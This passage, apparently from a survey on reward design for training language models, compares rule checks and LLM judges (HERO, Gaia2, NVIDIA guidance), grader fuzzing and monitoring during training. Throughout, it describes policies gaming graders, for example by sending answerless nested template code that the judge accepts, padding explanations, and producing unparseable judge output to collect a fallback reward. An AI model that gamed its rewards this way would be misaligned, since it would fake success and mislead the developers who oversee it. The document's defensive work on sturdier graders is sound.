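| Both kinds | 55.1 and 54.0 | 56.1 and 58.9 | 58.8 and 64.1 |

HERO scored highest throughout, and on a second, weaker model it beat the better of the two single rewards by 2 to 6 points. The rule alone did worst when the training problems were hard to check, and it often rejected every answer to them. The reward model's scores on all four easy tests are identical in the second and third rows of the original results, which suggests a copying error.

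Most of the gain came from grading the rejected answers. Accuracy on the hard-to-check tests rose from 62.2 to 65.2 when the reward model distinguished only among accepted answers, to 68.4 when it distinguished only among rejected ones, and to 73.2 when it did both.

The rule also gives the least protection here. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the rule rejects them all, the reward model alone determines which become more probable. A small α doesn't help if training divides by the group's standard deviation, because the division cancels α. With evenly spaced scores, the top answer gets an advantage of about +1.4 whether α is 0.05 or 0.5. A policy could still learn to exploit the reward model on questions it can't answer. A developer could limit this by turning off the graded part in groups with no accepted answers, but would lose some of the benefit.

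HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easy-to-check tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on the hard ones. The weight is the same for every answer to a question, so dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it too. It can have an effect only if training applies it after that division or skips the division.

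### Exact checks on actions and a judge for text

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, divides the grading differently. Agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone with twelve apps. For each task, people wrote the shortest sequence of actions that changes the phone's data correctly. The grader checks only the actions that change data, so the agent can read and search freely.

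The grader first checks that the agent used the same tools the same number of times as the reference solution. It then tries to match each reference action to one of the agent's:

1. A program compares fields that must be exact, such as the identifier of the email the agent replied to.
2. An LLM judge compares flexible fields, such as the text of the reply, following instructions for that tool.
3. A program checks that every action on which this one depends came earlier.
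4. If the task sets a time, a program checks that the agent acted no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The agent passes only if every reference action has a match. For tasks with several turns, the grader can run after each turn and stop an agent that has already failed, to avoid running the remaining turns.

Froger and colleagues compared this grader with a judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Both graders used Llama 3.3 70B, and people had labelled 450 attempts.

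| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks with a judge for text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that about a third of the attempts succeeded. The judge alone must then have accepted roughly a third of the failed attempts, while the combined grader accepted about 1% or fewer. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the combined grader lowered recall to 89% but left precision at 98%. The team had adjusted the prompts for Llama, which may explain the lower recall. Precision probably did not change because the exact checks, which don't depend on the judge, had already rejected many failures.

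The exact checks also reject some reasonable behaviour. An agent fails if it sends a message through an app other than the one in the reference solution, or if it makes a mistake and then corrects it. The designers therefore had to write tasks with only one acceptable set of changes. This restriction is practical for a benchmark but would exclude many ordinary requests.

When Froger and colleagues used the grader as a reward, a policy learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user and the reward therefore depends almost entirely on the judge. The policy filled its messages with increasingly complicated template code that had many nested conditions but no answer, and the judge accepted them. The team then added a second judge check for message style on every task and saw no further exploitation in later experiments. They don't report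 how long those experiments ran.

The exploit appeared where the program had the least to check. If a search task has a short answer, such as the name of a city, the program could also check whether the agent's message contains that answer. The agent might then list several cities to get a match, but asking it to put its answer in a separate field would prevent this.

### Program checks inside a rubric

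A rubric can also include criteria that a program checks. Suppose a user asks for a clear summary of at most 150 words in three paragraphs. A program can count the words (weight 2) and paragraphs (weight 1), while a judge marks accuracy (weight 4) and clarity (weight 3).

If the reward is the weighted sum, a 600-word answer in a single paragraph that fools the judge on both of its criteria gets 0.7. An accurate answer that satisfies both limits but isn't clear enough also gets 0.7. If the two limits instead act as a gate, the long answer gets 0. The sum lets a judge's mistakes offset failed checks, so a gate is safer for anything the user explicitly required.

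A gate can slow learning at first. If the untrained policy almost never satisfies every limit at once, most groups will get only zeros. Adding up the program's checks gives partial credit. Some agent rewards, such as BTL-UI's in Hu and colleagues' survey, do this by adding separate scores for output format, screen region and action. A developer could start with a sum and switch to a gate once the policy regularly meets the limits.

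A word limit would also counter the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it has to suit the request, since some questions need a long answer.

### What laboratories recommend and use

NVIDIA recommends a deterministic check for exact answers, multiple choice, executable tests and known sequences of tool calls, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable at scale. It recommends an LLM judge for rubrics, for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing, and for subtle safety or style criteria, where instructions are easier to write than a program. The first step in its checklist is to decide whether a deterministic check is enough.

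The guidance lists the drawbacks of judges as extra time and cost, varying verdicts and position bias. To address position bias, one of NVIDIA's graders can call the judge a second time with the reference and the response swapped. The guidance omits the risk that a policy learns to exploit the judge, even though judges have accepted answers with no content when comparing meanings.

NVIDIA's refusal example gives an empty response a reward of zero without calling the judge, but a response of one punctuation mark would still reach the judge. The example also gives a fallback reward of 0.5 when the judge's verdict is unreadable. A refusal gets 0, so a policy would gain by writing something that makes the judge's output impossible to parse. Repeating the judge call, or leaving the response out of the training update, would avoid rewarding this.

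For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek divided grading between rules and rubrics much as NVIDIA suggests. Developers can also combine several graders within a single task, as Anthropic's refund example and Meta's HERO and Gaia2 do.

Other research systems try to make the judge harder to fool. ZeroGUI, by Hu and colleagues, queries a judge several times about screenshots of an attempt and accepts the attempt only if all the verdicts agree that it succeeded. If the judge in the earlier example gave three independent verdicts, false positives would fall from 20% to 0.8% and false negatives would rise from 5% to 14%. But an answer that the judge always accepts would still pass. ProRe instead gives the judge new evidence by having an agent inspect the live environment before the verdict. This is closer to an execution-based check and makes a false claim in the transcript less useful to a policy.

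### Testing a grader before training

A developer can look for errors in a grader by giving it many deliberately bad outputs, a method software engineers call fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a tool that does this for mathematics answers, tool calls and short programs. It runs each output through two versions of the grader, one with known bugs and a stricter one, and records every output that only the buggy version accepts. The table shows how the share of wrong outputs that the buggy version accepted fell as the author repaired it.

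| Grader | At first | After successive repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 23% after requiring a marked final answer, 0% after tightening the numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 87% | 75% after checking the tool's name, 37% after checking the arguments, 0% after three stricter format checks |
| Programs | 55% | 26% after ignoring printed text, 0% after adding hidden tests |

These percentages don't estimate how often the graders would err in training, because the author designed the outputs to trigger the bugs. They are more useful for deciding what to repair first. For example, once the mathematics grader required a marked answer, a check for contradictory answers made no difference.

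The paper also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them, and both accepted all 40 correct outputs. But the stricter checker could read only 76% of the outputs, compared with 90% for Math-Verify, so it might reject more correct answers in other formats. A third program, which checks the structure of tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong outputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low false positive rate is therefore useful only if the grader also accepts correct outputs.

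In a simple simulation that chose among fixed templates, the buggy mathematics grader gave an average reward of 0.97 when only 15% of the outputs were correct. The author didn't train a language model on these graders.

Another way to test a grader is to alter a solution known to be correct, as Xin did with stored answers. Froger and colleagues did this with Gaia2's reference solutions, making some changes that kept the solution valid and others that broke it. For example, a reworded email with the same meaning should still pass, but the same email sent to the wrong person should fail. These tests find only the errors someone thought of, and the altered solutions may not resemble what an agent would do. The team therefore also used the 450 labelled attempts from real agents.

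When a grader gives scores instead of a pass or fail, which of two outputs it scores higher matters more than the exact score of either. Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error using six kinds of explanation, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones, for each of 60 cases. Most developers have no exact scores to compare the grader's with, but they can build pairs in which one answer is clearly better by adding irrelevant sentences to a good answer or deleting its conclusion. If the judge scores the padded version higher in many pairs, training on its scores will probably produce padded answers.

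A ten-step pilot run takes little compute and can show whether the policy can learn from the reward. If the scores within most groups are identical from the start, either the grader is too easy to satisfy, as with the outcome check, or the questions are too hard.

### Watching the grader during training

The reward rises whether a policy is improving or exploiting the grader, so a developer can't use it to tell when exploitation has begun. A separate reference judge gives a second measurement, which Mahmoud and colleagues used to calculate their exploitation rate. The reference judge should differ from the training judge in more than size, and preferably come from another company, because Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool two judges at once.

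The extra cost of a reference judge can be small. In a run with 512 answers per step, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a reference judge that graded 300 answers every 25 steps would make about 2% as many calls as a judge that graded every answer. Even if each of its calls cost ten times as much, it would add less than a quarter to the cost of judging. If some questions have checkable answers, a program can serve as the reference for those at almost no cost.

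Tracking specific properties of the answers also helps. With the sufficiency check, the average number of features the policy cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Over the same steps, the explanations got eight to ten words shorter, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding.

A single benchmark score can also hide a model's habit of citing almost every feature. Arunkumar and colleagues tested six versions of the model on 80 cases based on real access rules. The version trained with the sufficiency check had the highest combined score, 0.779, although the differences between versions were within the margin of error. Its separate scores for recall (0.965) and precision (0.702) revealed the habit. These rules had few features, so citing them all lowered precision less than it had in training.

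If the reward and the reference judge's score begin to diverge, the developer can stop training and return to a checkpoint from before the divergence. Reading the answers on which the two graders disagree most should show what the policy has learned. A repair that blocks only a single phrase or symbol may not work for long, since Lyu and colleagues' policies soon learned to use another. Gaia2's style check covered a whole class of unreadable messages, which may be why it worked better. Before restarting training, the developer can run the repaired grader on stored answers from before and after the divergence to confirm that it rejects the exploit and still accepts good answers.
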